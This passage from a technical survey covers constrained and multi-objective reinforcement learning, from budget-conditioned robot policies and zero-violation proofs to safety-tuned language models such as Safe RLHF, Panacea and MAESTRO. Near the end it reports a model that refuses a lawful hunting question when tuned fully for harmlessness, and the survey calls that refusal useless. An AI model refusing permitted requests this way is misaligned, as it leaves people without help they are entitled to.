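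Brahmanage and Kumar prove that such a policy always has a permitted action and meets the limit on average, provided that $d$ is at least the lowest achievable expected cost. The reasoning is short. Since $Q_c^\star(s,a)$ equals the immediate cost plus the discounted average of $V_c^\star(s')$, the update makes

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b'] = b - c(s,a).$$

On average, then, the budget falls by exactly the cost incurred. A permitted action also leaves $b'$ at least as large as $V_c^\star(s')$, so the budget never goes below zero and the total expected cost can't exceed the starting budget.

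The rule can also exclude good policies. In the earlier pair of wards, the robot could either clean the busy ward with 8 close passes or wait outside, and it could clean the quiet ward with none. The lowest achievable cost is zero in both, so with a limit of 5 the rule allows up to 5 close passes in each, and the robot has to wait whenever the ward is busy. Always cleaning would meet the original limit, with an average of 4 close passes, and would clean five more rooms on average. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that the rule may be stricter than the original limit.

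The proof assumes exact values of $V_c^\star$ and $Q_c^\star$, which BCRL must estimate from recordings. The trained network also has no separate filter to block forbidden actions. It learns from recorded actions paired with budgets large enough to permit them, and tends to stay close to those examples.

Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with four other methods that accept different limits without retraining. The table gives each method's average cost as a percentage of the limit, over three limits per task. It also gives the number of the 28 individually listed tasks on which that average exceeded 100%. LSPC is another 2025 method that learns from recordings.

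| Method | Navigation and speed (21 tasks) | Running and circling (8 tasks) | Driving (9 tasks) | Listed tasks above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 106% | 104% | 80% | 12 |
| CAPS | 76% | 86% | 54% | 3 |
| CCAC | 318% | 107% | 7% | 9 |
| LSPC | 110% | 101% | 124% | 17 |
| BCRL | 57% | 67% | 81% | 0 |

BCRL has the best record, although averaging over three limits can hide a violation of the strictest one. CCAC's 7% in driving isn't a success, because its reward was lower than that of the worst recorded driving. The results for CCAC and LSPC show that a method can take a limit as input and still exceed it on many tasks.

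### Cost estimates that err low

CCPO, DVAC and BCRL all compare the limit with a learned estimate of future cost, which ordinary training tends to make too low. Suppose three actions earn the same return and each truly costs 5, but the network estimates 3, 5 and 7. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the action with the estimate of 3. Q-learning then uses that 3 as the target for earlier states, so their estimates also become too low.

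If the estimates are 20% too low, a hospital that enters a limit of 5 can get 6.25 close passes. The error may differ between limits, so checking one limit isn't enough to correct the others. Strict limits are a particular concern because close passes are rare under a cautious policy, so the network has few examples to learn from.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, measured this error for a fixed limit by comparing estimated costs with the costs in recorded episodes. In navigation tasks where costs are rare, the estimates were too low early in training, and the agents broke the limit in both training and testing. Li and colleagues concluded that these low estimates, rather than how the agent explores, were the main obstacle there. Their method, COX-Q, uses several cost estimates and favours the higher ones. Its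 estimation error shrank towards zero during training, while the other methods remained too cautious or unstable.

The same work includes driving tests with a cost of 10 per crash and a limit of 0.01, which allows one crash in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q generally had the fewest accidents of the methods tested, but it still collided or left the road in about 7 of every 1,000 episodes at an intersection, 10 at a T-junction and 52 when overtaking.

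A method that is cautious about the weighted sum of return and cost can still be optimistic about cost. Suppose one network predicts a return of 10 and a cost of 4, and another predicts a return of 7 and a cost of 2. With a multiplier of 1, subtracting cost from return gives totals of 6 and 5. The method uses the lower total, so it adopts the second prediction, which has the lower cost. In tests in *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026), a one-legged hopping robot trained this way fell in 253 of 1,000 episodes, compared with 16 when the method was cautious about reward and safety separately.

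Too much caution can reduce reward: in COP-Q's navigation tests, two methods that made separate cautious estimates of reward and safety had almost no safety cost but earned far less reward. COP-Q stays fully cautious about safety but uses the correlation between the errors in the two estimates to be less cautious about reward. It reduced the hopping robot's falls to 7, and a humanoid fell in 31 of 1,000 episodes, compared with over 900 under every other method. However, when the safety signal recorded only whether the robot was upright, training became unstable for two of the robots and COP-Q lost its safety advantage.

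Training can still be unsafe even when the final estimates are better. DVAC keeps drawing random multipliers, so its agent runs unsafe policies even late in training. COX-Q limits how far exploration can raise the expected cost, but this works only if its cost estimates are accurate, and early in training they are not.

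## 2024 to 2026: constraints kept apart from preferences, and proofs of zero violation

The people who set a robot's safety limit are often not the people who decide what it should work on. A hospital might set a limit of 5 close passes for every ward and let each ward decide how much it values clean rooms compared with delivered meals. The preference weights then apply only to the rewards. A preference-conditioned network takes the weights for rooms and meals as input and has to stay within 5 close passes whatever the weights are. Since close passes have no weight, users can't make the robot unsafe by weighting them too low.

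### The safe Pareto front

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Balanced*, call a policy safe Pareto optimal if it meets every limit and no other policy that meets them dominates it. One might try to find these policies by computing the ordinary front over the rewards and then deleting the unsafe policies, but that can give the wrong answer. Suppose the robot has only two policies:

| Policy | Rooms | Meals | Close passes |
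|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 5 | 8 |

E is better than D on both rewards, so it dominates D and is the only policy on the ordinary Pareto front. E exceeds the limit, and deleting it from that front leaves the hospital with no policy, although D meets the limit and belongs to the safe Pareto front. The hospital has to remove the unsafe policies before comparing the rest. An algorithm that discards dominated policies as it learns may already have discarded D by the time someone applies the limit.

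If close passes count as a third objective, E no longer dominates D, so the hospital can safely delete E later. But the front gains a dimension, and a conditioned network needs a third weight that someone has to set correctly. Keeping the limit separate avoids both problems, but the network is then trained for only one limit.

### Steps that improve every reward

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a preference-conditioned network with fixed constraint limits. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the network's parameters improve that objective fastest. Following a weighted sum of these gradients can improve one objective while making another worse. Kim and colleagues argue that such conflicts leave training stuck with poor policies, such as one that makes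 a walking robot fall over repeatedly.

Their method, CoMOGA, turns the rewards into conditions on each training step. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of reward $i$, $b_k$ the gradient of cost $k$, $J_k$ the current cost and $d_k$ its limit. CoMOGA looks for the smallest step $\Delta$ that meets all the conditions:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \Delta^\top H \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^\top \Delta \ge \omega_i e_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad J_k + b_k^\top \Delta \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

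The matrix $H$ defines the size of a step, $\omega_i$ is the preference weight, and $e_i$ is the most that reward $i$ could gain from one step of the permitted size. If the solution is larger than the permitted size, CoMOGA shortens it. If the current policy exceeds a limit, CoMOGA drops the conditions on the rewards and only reduces the costs.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters and training may change them by a step of length 1. The gradient is (3, 0) for rooms and (−4, 3) for meals, rooms and meals have equal weight, and no limit is close to being reached.

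| Method | Step | Change in rooms | Change in meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (−0.32, 0.95) | −0.95 | +4.11 |
| CoMOGA | (0.32, 0.95) | +0.95 | +1.58 |

The weighted sum gains more in total but loses rooms. CoMOGA gains less in meals so that both rewards improve. It calculates such a step for many sampled preferences, then trains a single network to imitate all the resulting policies.

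Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version converges to a policy on the safe Pareto front if there are finitely many states and actions and some policy is strictly safe, meaning its expected costs are strictly below every limit. The theorem doesn't bound how often or how far the policy exceeds a limit during training.

In two of the six tasks, a two-legged and a four-legged robot had to follow speed commands while using little energy, subject to three constraints on balance, height and the timing of their steps. In the other four, robots had to navigate to goals without hitting obstacles. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on all six tasks, and its average costs met every limit by the end of training. PD-MORL and LP3, the earlier method that learns preferences and policies together, each broke a limit on at least one task. Most of the competing methods were not designed for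 constraints, so Kim and colleagues added Lagrange multipliers to them, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

A more informative test changed one part of CoMOGA at a time on the two walking robots. Replacing the conditions on rewards with a weighted sum lowered the hypervolume, but the robots still met the limits reliably. Replacing the conditions on costs with Lagrange multipliers made the costs unstable. The safety in these tests therefore seems to come from how CoMOGA handles the limits, while avoiding conflicts seems mainly to improve the rewards.

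The rule that no reward may get worse can also override a ward's preferences. A ward that cares only about meals can set the weight on rooms to zero, but CoMOGA still rejects any step that loses rooms, even if it would gain many meals. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the front. Their measure of how evenly the policies are spread doesn't reveal this, because it divides the gaps between policies by the width of the front the method found.

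### Correcting a violation after it happens

Gu and colleagues' algorithm switches between improving rewards and reducing costs. In each round, it estimates the current policy's returns and costs. If the costs are within their limits, up to a tolerance, it looks for a step that maximizes the smallest weighted gain among the rewards. Otherwise, it picks one cost that is over its limit and takes a step aimed only at reducing that cost. At the end, it returns a policy drawn at random from the rounds in which the limits held.

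For problems with finitely many states and actions, Gu and colleagues prove that the policy approaches a safe Pareto-optimal one, and they bound the violation. According to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the bound on the expected violation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. A bound of 5 close passes after 100 rounds would fall to 2.5 after 400 and 0.5 after 10,000, but it would never reach zero. The algorithm can also correct an unsafe policy only after adopting it.

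Gu and colleagues report that their method balances reward and safety better on simulated robots than LP3 and CRPO, an earlier constrained method for a single reward. They built this benchmark themselves. Their method produces one policy per run, so a ward with different priorities needs a new run.

Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, remove the choice of preference. They look for the policy whose lowest reward is as high as possible within the limits, which suits problems where fairness matters. If one safe policy gives two wards 6 and 4 clean rooms and another gives them 5 each, the method picks the second. Papernotes' summary of the same title describes an algorithm that rewrites the task with occupancy measures and searches for the right weights by gradient descent. Park and colleagues analyse its convergence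 and test it on problems small enough for a table. The hospital gets one fair policy for its limit but can't choose another point on the safe front.

### A requirement on how the episode ends

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, control the powertrain of a heavy-duty hybrid vehicle. The battery must end a trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. Their conditioned network takes weights for six costs, including fuel, battery ageing and exhaust emissions. The final charge requirement has no weight and applies to every preference.

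The method trains on groups of trips that share the same driving cycle and the same weights. It reinforces actions from trips that did better than the group's average, so it needs no second network to estimate values. Some earlier methods divide each cost by how much it varies within the group before applying the weights. Rownak and colleagues prove that this changes the user's preference. If two costs have equal weights but one varies four times as much as the other, the more variable cost gets an effective weight of 0.2 and the other gets 0.8, and these weights change again as the policy learns. The new method applies the weights first and rescales only the total, which preserves the ratio the user set.

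A multiplier penalises trips that end outside the permitted range. It rises after a batch of trips with any violation and falls slowly after a batch with none. After many batches without violations, it could fall almost to zero and training would no longer discourage them, so Rownak and colleagues give it a minimum value. They prove that if this minimum is above a critical value, any policy that perfectly minimises the penalised cost also meets the requirement. The critical value varies with the preference and is not known in advance, so the minimum has to be high enough for every preference. They do not claim that training converges.

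Their last theorem concerns a common step before deployment. During training, the policy adds random noise to its actions so that it can explore, but in use it takes the average action without noise. Suppose the final charge is $54.7 + u^2$, where $u$ is the action, and the policy picks 0.5 or −0.5 at random. Every training trip then ends at 54.95%, inside the range. Without noise the action is 0 and the trip ends at 54.7%, which is 0.1 points too low. Rownak and colleagues prove that

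$$\text{violation without noise} \;\le\; \text{average violation with noise} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, C \sum_t \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t.$$

$C$ measures how strongly the final charge curves as the actions change, and the sum is the total variance of the noise. In the example, the extra term is 0.25, which is larger than the actual violation of 0.1. Testing the noisy policy for safety therefore does not test the policy that the vehicle will use.

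In one training run that Rownak and colleagues call representative, the policies for all 32 tested preferences ended within the range on six driving cycles, including some not in the training data. Over ten runs, the method met the requirement for more preferences on average than a similar method with a value network. The tests cover only one type of vehicle.

### A coin toss with a known safe policy

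Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that the limit holds for every policy the robot executes, starting with the first episode. Some earlier work had proved this for a single reward, and they believe theirs are the first sample-efficient algorithms to do it for several. The robot isn't given the transition probabilities, rewards or costs in advance, but it is given one strictly safe policy and that policy's expected cost $\gamma$, which is below the limit $\tau$. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest using a cautious rule-based controller as the safe policy. The hospital could use policy C, which cleans only 2 rooms but makes no close passes.

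Their first algorithm, CSTRL, learns a policy for one preference. The preference enters through the smooth Tchebycheff score, with each reward compared to the best value that any safe policy can reach. Every safe Pareto-optimal policy minimises this score for some choice of positive weights, provided that policies may randomise. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot averages the rewards, costs and transitions it has seen so far and calculates an error margin for each estimate. The margins shrink as it visits a state and action more often.
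2. It adds the error margins to the rewards, so actions that it knows little about look attractive. It then moves its policy a small step towards higher estimated reward.
3. It adjusts the result to meet the limit according to a low estimate of the costs, with the error margin subtracted. The new policy might be safe, but the robot has no proof yet.
4. It calculates the highest cost $U$ that the new policy could have, given what the robot has seen. It then follows a mixture policy that picks either the new policy or the known safe one.

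The probability of using the known safe policy is

$$\psi = \frac{\max(0,\ U-\tau)}{\max(U-\gamma,\ \tau-\gamma)}.$$

If $U$ is above the limit, the highest possible average cost is $(1-\psi)U + \psi\gamma$, which equals $\tau$. If $U$ is within the limit, $\psi$ is zero and the robot always uses the new policy. With several limits, the robot uses the largest $\psi$. If no policy meets the limits even with the low cost estimates, the robot uses the known safe policy.

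Suppose a shift has ten steps with at most one close pass in each, and the limit is 5 close passes per shift. The maximum cost $d$ is then 10. The table gives the probability of using the known safe policy if that policy averages 1 or 4.5 close passes per shift.

| Highest possible cost $U$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 4.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 91% |
| 8 | 43% | 86% |
| 6 | 20% | 67% |
| 5.5 | 11% | 50% |
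| 5 or less | 0% | 0% |

The low estimate of cost lets the robot consider policies it can't yet prove safe, and the high estimate determines how often it may try them. If the robot considered only policies it could already prove safe, it might never collect the data to show that a better one is safe too.

The Tchebycheff score also requires the best safe value of each reward, which is unknown. CSTRL therefore trains one extra policy for each reward, with the same protection. With two rewards, each round takes three shifts: one for rooms, one for meals and one for the desired balance.

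### What zero violation means

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy CSTRL returns and every policy it executes meet the limits, including the extra ones. The proof requires only that the true costs and transition probabilities are within their error margins. In that case, $U$ is at least the new policy's true cost, and the random choice keeps the average within the limit.

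An "executed policy" in this theorem includes the random choice at the start of the episode. In the first episode, the robot has learned nothing yet, so its new policy picks every action at random and could make 10 close passes. With $\gamma = 1$, the robot follows that policy with probability 44%. The episode still counts as safe under the theorem because the expected cost before the random choice is at most 5, but a patient on a ward where the robot is already moving at random would probably not consider it safe.

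Li and colleagues also prove a version for what they call stepwise safety, in which each limit applies to one time step. The limit is again on expected cost, so a single run can still exceed it.

The hospital can choose a small $\delta$ without widening the error margin much. For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, 2 rewards and 10,000 rounds, the margin for a cost after 100 visits is 0.34 at $\delta = 5\%$ and 0.36 at $\delta = 0.1\%$. Collecting enough data is harder. Over ten steps, a margin of 0.34 adds up to 3.4 close passes, so a policy with an estimated cost of 4 has a $U$ of at least 7.4. With $\gamma = 1$, the robot then has to use the known safe policy on at least 37% of shifts. After 1,000 visits to each state and action at each step, that share drops to about 2%, leaving aside the uncertainty about transitions.

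The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, and it assumes that transition probabilities and costs stay the same between episodes. A robot with a camera doesn't meet the first condition. If the wards become busier after training, neither the old estimates nor the proof applies.

At the end, CSTRL averages the occupancy measures of all its main policies and derives a single policy from the average. Because the limits are linear, the average of safe occupancy measures is also safe. Qiu and colleagues' earlier algorithm returned a random mixture of policies. A single policy makes the robot's behaviour easier to explain, although it may still randomise at each step. However, the formula for the average, as written, uses the true transition probabilities, which the robot doesn't know. A robot could get the same expected returns and costs without them by drawing one of the stored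 policies, including its random fallback, before each shift.

### The price of a small safety margin

A second theorem bounds how far the returned policy's score is from the best possible safe score. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the largest term is

$$\frac{d^2}{(\tau-\gamma)^2}\; H^3 S^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}.$$

The first factor depends on the margin $\tau-\gamma$ between the limit and the known safe policy's cost. For $d = 10$ and $\tau = 5$, it takes these values:

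| Known safe policy's cost $\gamma$ | Margin | Factor | Rounds for the same bound, relative to $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 256 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 400 | 4,096 |

The factor is 64 times larger at $\gamma = 4.5$ than at $\gamma = 1$. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the robot needs 64² = 4,096 times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

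A small margin slows learning because the robot has to use the known safe policy more often at the same level of uncertainty about the new one. It then gathers less experience with the new policy, so the uncertainty lasts longer. A stricter limit has the same effect as a less cautious safe policy. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the hospital lowers the limit from 5 to 3, the factor rises from 6.25 to 25.

The bound is much too loose to predict how well a real robot would do. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and a factor of 6.25, the term is about 12.5 million divided by $\sqrt{T}$. Scores can differ by at most 10, so the bound is uninformative until $T$ passes roughly 1.6 trillion rounds. The safety theorem doesn't have this problem because it holds from the first round. A hospital would therefore know that CSTRL meets the limit on average, but not whether it ever learns to clean more rooms than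 the cautious policy. Experiments could help answer that, but Li and colleagues report none.

### Exploring once for every preference

CSTRL has to explore again whenever the preference changes. The second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores only once, like the variant that Qiu and colleagues proposed for problems without limits. During exploration, PF-CSTRL replaces the rewards with a measure of uncertainty, so the robot goes where its estimates of rewards and transitions are least certain. Like CSTRL, it chooses randomly between the new policy and the known safe one, which keeps every exploration policy within the limits.

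In the planning stage, the robot doesn't act. For each ward's weights, the algorithm runs $K$ rounds of calculation on the stored data, with the same update and the same protection as before. Li and colleagues prove that the planned policies are also safe. The proof uses only the error margins for costs and transitions, which don't depend on the preference, so a single failure probability $\delta$ covers all the wards' requests together.

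The bound on the score now has one part that shrinks with exploration and another that shrinks with calculation:

$$\frac{d^2}{(\tau-\gamma)^2}\; H^4 S^2 \sqrt{\frac{A}{T}} \;+\; \frac{H}{\sqrt{K}} \;+\; \frac{H^2}{\mu K} \;+\; \frac{\mu}{K},$$

where $\mu$ is the smoothing parameter of the Tchebycheff score. A larger $K$ costs only computer time, but it can't make up for too little exploration. In the example with 10 steps and 100 states, the exploration term is 100 times larger than the main term for CSTRL, so the same bound requires 10,000 times as many rounds. Both bounds describe the worst case, and the real difference may be far smaller. If it were that large, a hospital with only a few wards would do better to run CSTRL once for each.

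Wards can therefore change their preferences without new exploration, but both theorems assume the limit is fixed before exploration starts. Lowering it afterwards might still work, because the planning stage computes $U$ from the stored data without using the old limit. The safety argument therefore appears to hold for any new limit above the safe policy's cost, although Li and colleagues don't prove this. Raising the limit would be less useful, because the robot has explored only under the old one and may know little about the policies the new one would allow. The algorithm would then keep falling back on the known safe policy.

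### When the safe policy is unknown

A hospital may trust a cautious policy without knowing exactly how many close passes it makes. In that case, the robot first runs only this policy and counts them. This phase ends once the average is clearly below the limit. From then on, the robot uses a deliberately high estimate of that average. Every shift in this phase is safe, so the guarantee of zero violation still holds. The high estimate at most halves the margin, which makes the factor in the bound at most four times larger. For a single limit of 5 close passes per shift, a maximum of 10, a million rounds and $\delta = 5\%$, the phase takes at most about 900 shifts if the true margin is 4 and about 58,000 if it is 0.5.

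If the hospital knows no safe policy, the guarantee doesn't cover the first part of training. Li and colleagues then assume only that a strictly safe policy exists, and the robot has to find one by trial and error. One learner puts more weight on the limits that are closest to being broken, or broken by the most, and another looks for a policy that lowers those costs. The robot stops searching once the total margin over all its shifts so far is large enough. Its safe policy is a random draw from all the policies it has tried. Some of these may be unsafe, but their average cost is below every limit.

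| What the hospital knows | What happens first | Guarantee, with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| A safe policy and its cost | Nothing extra | Every executed policy meets the limits |
| A safe policy but not its cost | The robot runs it to measure the cost | Every executed policy meets the limits |
| Only that a safe policy exists | The robot searches by trial and error | The search may break the limits, but later policies meet them |

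Li and colleagues describe the total violation in the last case as constant, because it stops growing once the search ends, however long the robot works afterwards. The constant can still be very large. If the search takes $t_s$ episodes, the total violation is at most $d\,t_s$, and for $n$ limits and a largest achievable margin $\varrho$ they bound $t_s$ by roughly

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 A + n d^2}{\varrho^2}.$$

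With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and a margin of 4, this is about 25 million shifts, again without constants and logarithms. An actual search might be much shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A hospital could run the search in a simulator, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulated wards. Someone would still have to check that the resulting policy meets the limits on a real ward before using it there as the safe one.

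## From 2023: one language model for many balances of helpfulness and harm

CSTRL must keep counts for every state, which is impossible for a language model because its state is the entire text so far. Otherwise a language model fits the same framework. Its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the old text with that token added, so the transitions are not random. The return is a score for how helpful the finished response is, and the safety cost is a score for how harmful it is. No sensor can count harm in a text the way one counts close passes, so both scores usually come from other networks trained to predict human judgements.

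### Safe RLHF and its single limit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness because a single overall comparison mixes the two. Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

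A reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a prompt $x$, a more harmful response $y_1$ and a less harmful one $y_2$, the cost model minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is 1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term gives the more harmful response the higher cost. The other two put the boundary between harmless and harmful at zero.

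Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d.$$

Training with a Lagrange multiplier then produces one model for one limit, and a different limit requires more training.

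The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. From the second round onwards, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also rated the final model as more helpful, so it had not simply learned to refuse.

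For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the responses. A fixed weight could still work, because the best policy under a cost limit also maximises a weighted sum with the right weight. Safe RLHF's advantage may come from a weight between the tested ones, or from changing the weight during training.

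### How safe responses can pay for harmful ones

The label terms make $\sigma(C)$ a rough estimate of the probability that a response is harmful. A cost of 4 corresponds to 98%, and a cost of −2 to 12%. One response with a cost of 4 and two with a cost of −2 average zero, so a limit of zero on the average cost allows a third of the responses to be almost certainly harmful. Training can allow even more harmful responses by lowering the cost of those that are already safe. If the safe responses reach −4, half of all responses can have a cost of 4.

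A cost of 1 for each harmful response and 0 for any other would prevent this, because the average cost would be the share of harmful responses. Lowering the limit on Safe RLHF's cost makes the rule stricter, but the limit doesn't correspond to a fixed share of harmful responses. To find the share, a developer has to have people read the responses, as Dai and colleagues did.

### Averaging the parameters of separate models

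The first way to offer many balances is to train one model for each objective and combine them later. In rewarded soups, a method from 2023, each model starts from the same network and maximises a single reward. For preference weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the method averages every parameter of the two models:

$$\theta(w) = w_1\theta^{(1)} + w_2\theta^{(2)}.$$

The user chooses the interpolation weights, and the new model needs no further training. But training does not directly optimize the interpolated models. Rewarded soups relies on the assumption that the models on a straight line between the parameters of two good models include good compromises.

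Averaging the parameters of two models creates a new network, whereas a mixture policy picks one of the models at random for each prompt. Suppose one model gives harmful responses to 10% of prompts and the other to 2%. If a coin toss decides which one answers each prompt, the expected rate is exactly 6%. The averaged network's rate could be higher or lower than that, so someone has to measure it for every setting.

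Bone Soups, a 2025 method, trains the models on skewed combinations of the rewards, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and the reverse. It then corrects for the skew when calculating the averaging weights. With a simple linear correction, a user who wants 60% helpfulness would get an average with weights of 0.75 on the first model and 0.25 on the second, since $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. Helpfulness alone would need weights of 1.75 and −0.75, which extrapolate beyond the two trained models.

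### Putting the weights inside one model

Panacea, published in 2024, trains a single model for all weights, like the conditioned networks for games and robots. It builds on LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. Leaving out a scale factor, Panacea writes a corrected matrix as

$$W = W_0 + U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k,\,w_1,\dots,w_m)\,V^\top.$$

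Training learns $U$, $V$ and the numbers $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, and the user sets $w_1,\dots,w_m$, one for each objective. Each preference weight therefore controls how strongly one learned direction affects each layer. The objective is the average weighted score over randomly drawn weights,

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $J_w$ is the expected weighted sum of the scores when the model receives $w$. Panacea draws the weights evenly, except that it draws the extreme ones more often.

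Unlike rewarded soups, this objective trains the compromises directly. However, the distribution $p$ is fixed in advance, so a poor result for a few weights barely changes the average. Conditional Language Policy is another way to train one steerable model. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), the 2024 work on it found that a model that reads weights from its prompt is particularly sensitive to $p$.

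### Asking for scores or rules in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context, also from 2024, resembles the networks that take a wanted return and cost as input. It scores existing responses, writes the scores into their prompts, and trains the model to reproduce each response from the prompt that now contains its scores:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid x,\ r^{(1)}(x,y),\dots,r^{(M)}(x,y)\big)\big].$$

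At deployment, a function converts the user's preference weights into target scores. This requires knowing the range of each score. For example, if harmlessness scores range from −4 to 4, a linear conversion turns a weight of 0.75 into a target of 2.

A lucky outcome misled the robot that gambled on a crowded ward. Text has no random transitions, so the same response to the same prompt always gets the same score, but errors in the scoring model can cause a similar problem. If the scoring model wrongly gives some harmful responses a high harmlessness score, the language model learns to produce similar responses when someone requests that score. Lee and colleagues found evidence of such a problem when they rescored existing responses with reward models that no method had used in training. Rewards-in-Context did well under the original reward models but very poorly under the new ones, which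 suggests that it had fitted the particular scorers rather than helpfulness and harmlessness.

Controllable safety alignment, a 2024 framework, uses written rules instead of scores. An authorised person describes acceptable content in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), and the model is supposed to follow it. Rules are easier to understand than a numerical target such as 2, and they can prohibit a type of content outright, which a weight can't do. However, the model may still misread or ignore them.

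### Training on the weights that go worst

MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' own method, also uses the prompt. Its prompts begin with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. Training rewards the weighted sum of the scores, but it also adjusts how often each set of weights comes up:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

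$\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, which can favour balanced or extreme weights, depending on the positive numbers $\alpha_i$. After each batch, MAESTRO multiplies $\alpha_i$ by $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $g_i$ is an estimate of how much raising $\alpha_i$ would increase the average score and $\eta$ sets the step size. MAESTRO therefore samples weights with low scores more often. A low score can mean that the model has room to improve at those weights or that no model could do better, and this objective does not distinguish the two cases.

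The best fixed distribution depended on the objectives. Of the three tested, the one favouring balanced weights gave the best results for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs.

Lee and colleagues compared the resources six methods needed for training, using LLaMA-2-7B and BeaverTails, a dataset for safety training. They tested harmlessness and helpfulness at eleven settings.

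| Method | Models to keep | What the user sets | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per setting | 11 | which model to run | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | averaging weights | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | weights, corrected for the skew | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | target scores in the prompt | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1, with parameters for each objective | weights inside the layers | 20.37 |
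| MAESTRO | 1 | weights in the prompt | 8.95 |

The eleven separate models took about 9.3 hours each, so MAESTRO covered all the settings in roughly the time needed for one. It had the highest average hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives over five training runs. It also scored highest under the reward models that no method had used in training.

In one example, Lee and colleagues asked the model which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it added advice to check local laws and get a licence, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The refusal scores well on harmlessness but is useless to someone planning a legal hunting trip.

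*One Model for All* (2026) calls a model controllable if its behaviour varies systematically with the user's stated preferences. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) gives evidence of this for another method, whose score distributions shifted in the expected direction as the weights went from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). A model can be controllable in this sense and still exceed a limit on harm at every setting. For example, if its rate of harmful responses falls from 20% to 10% as the safety weight rises, it never meets a limit of 5%. Rewarded soups, Panacea, Rewards-in-Context and MAESTRO let the user move along an estimated front but have no limit on harm in their training objectives.

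### Limits on how often a response loses

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a dissertation completed in December of that year, returns to explicit constraints. Agnihotri doubts that users can express what they want as weights, because it is unclear what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MOPO) instead improves one main objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. It learns directly from people's comparisons, without a reward model:

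$$\max_\pi\ p(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_k(\pi \succ \mu) \ge b_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

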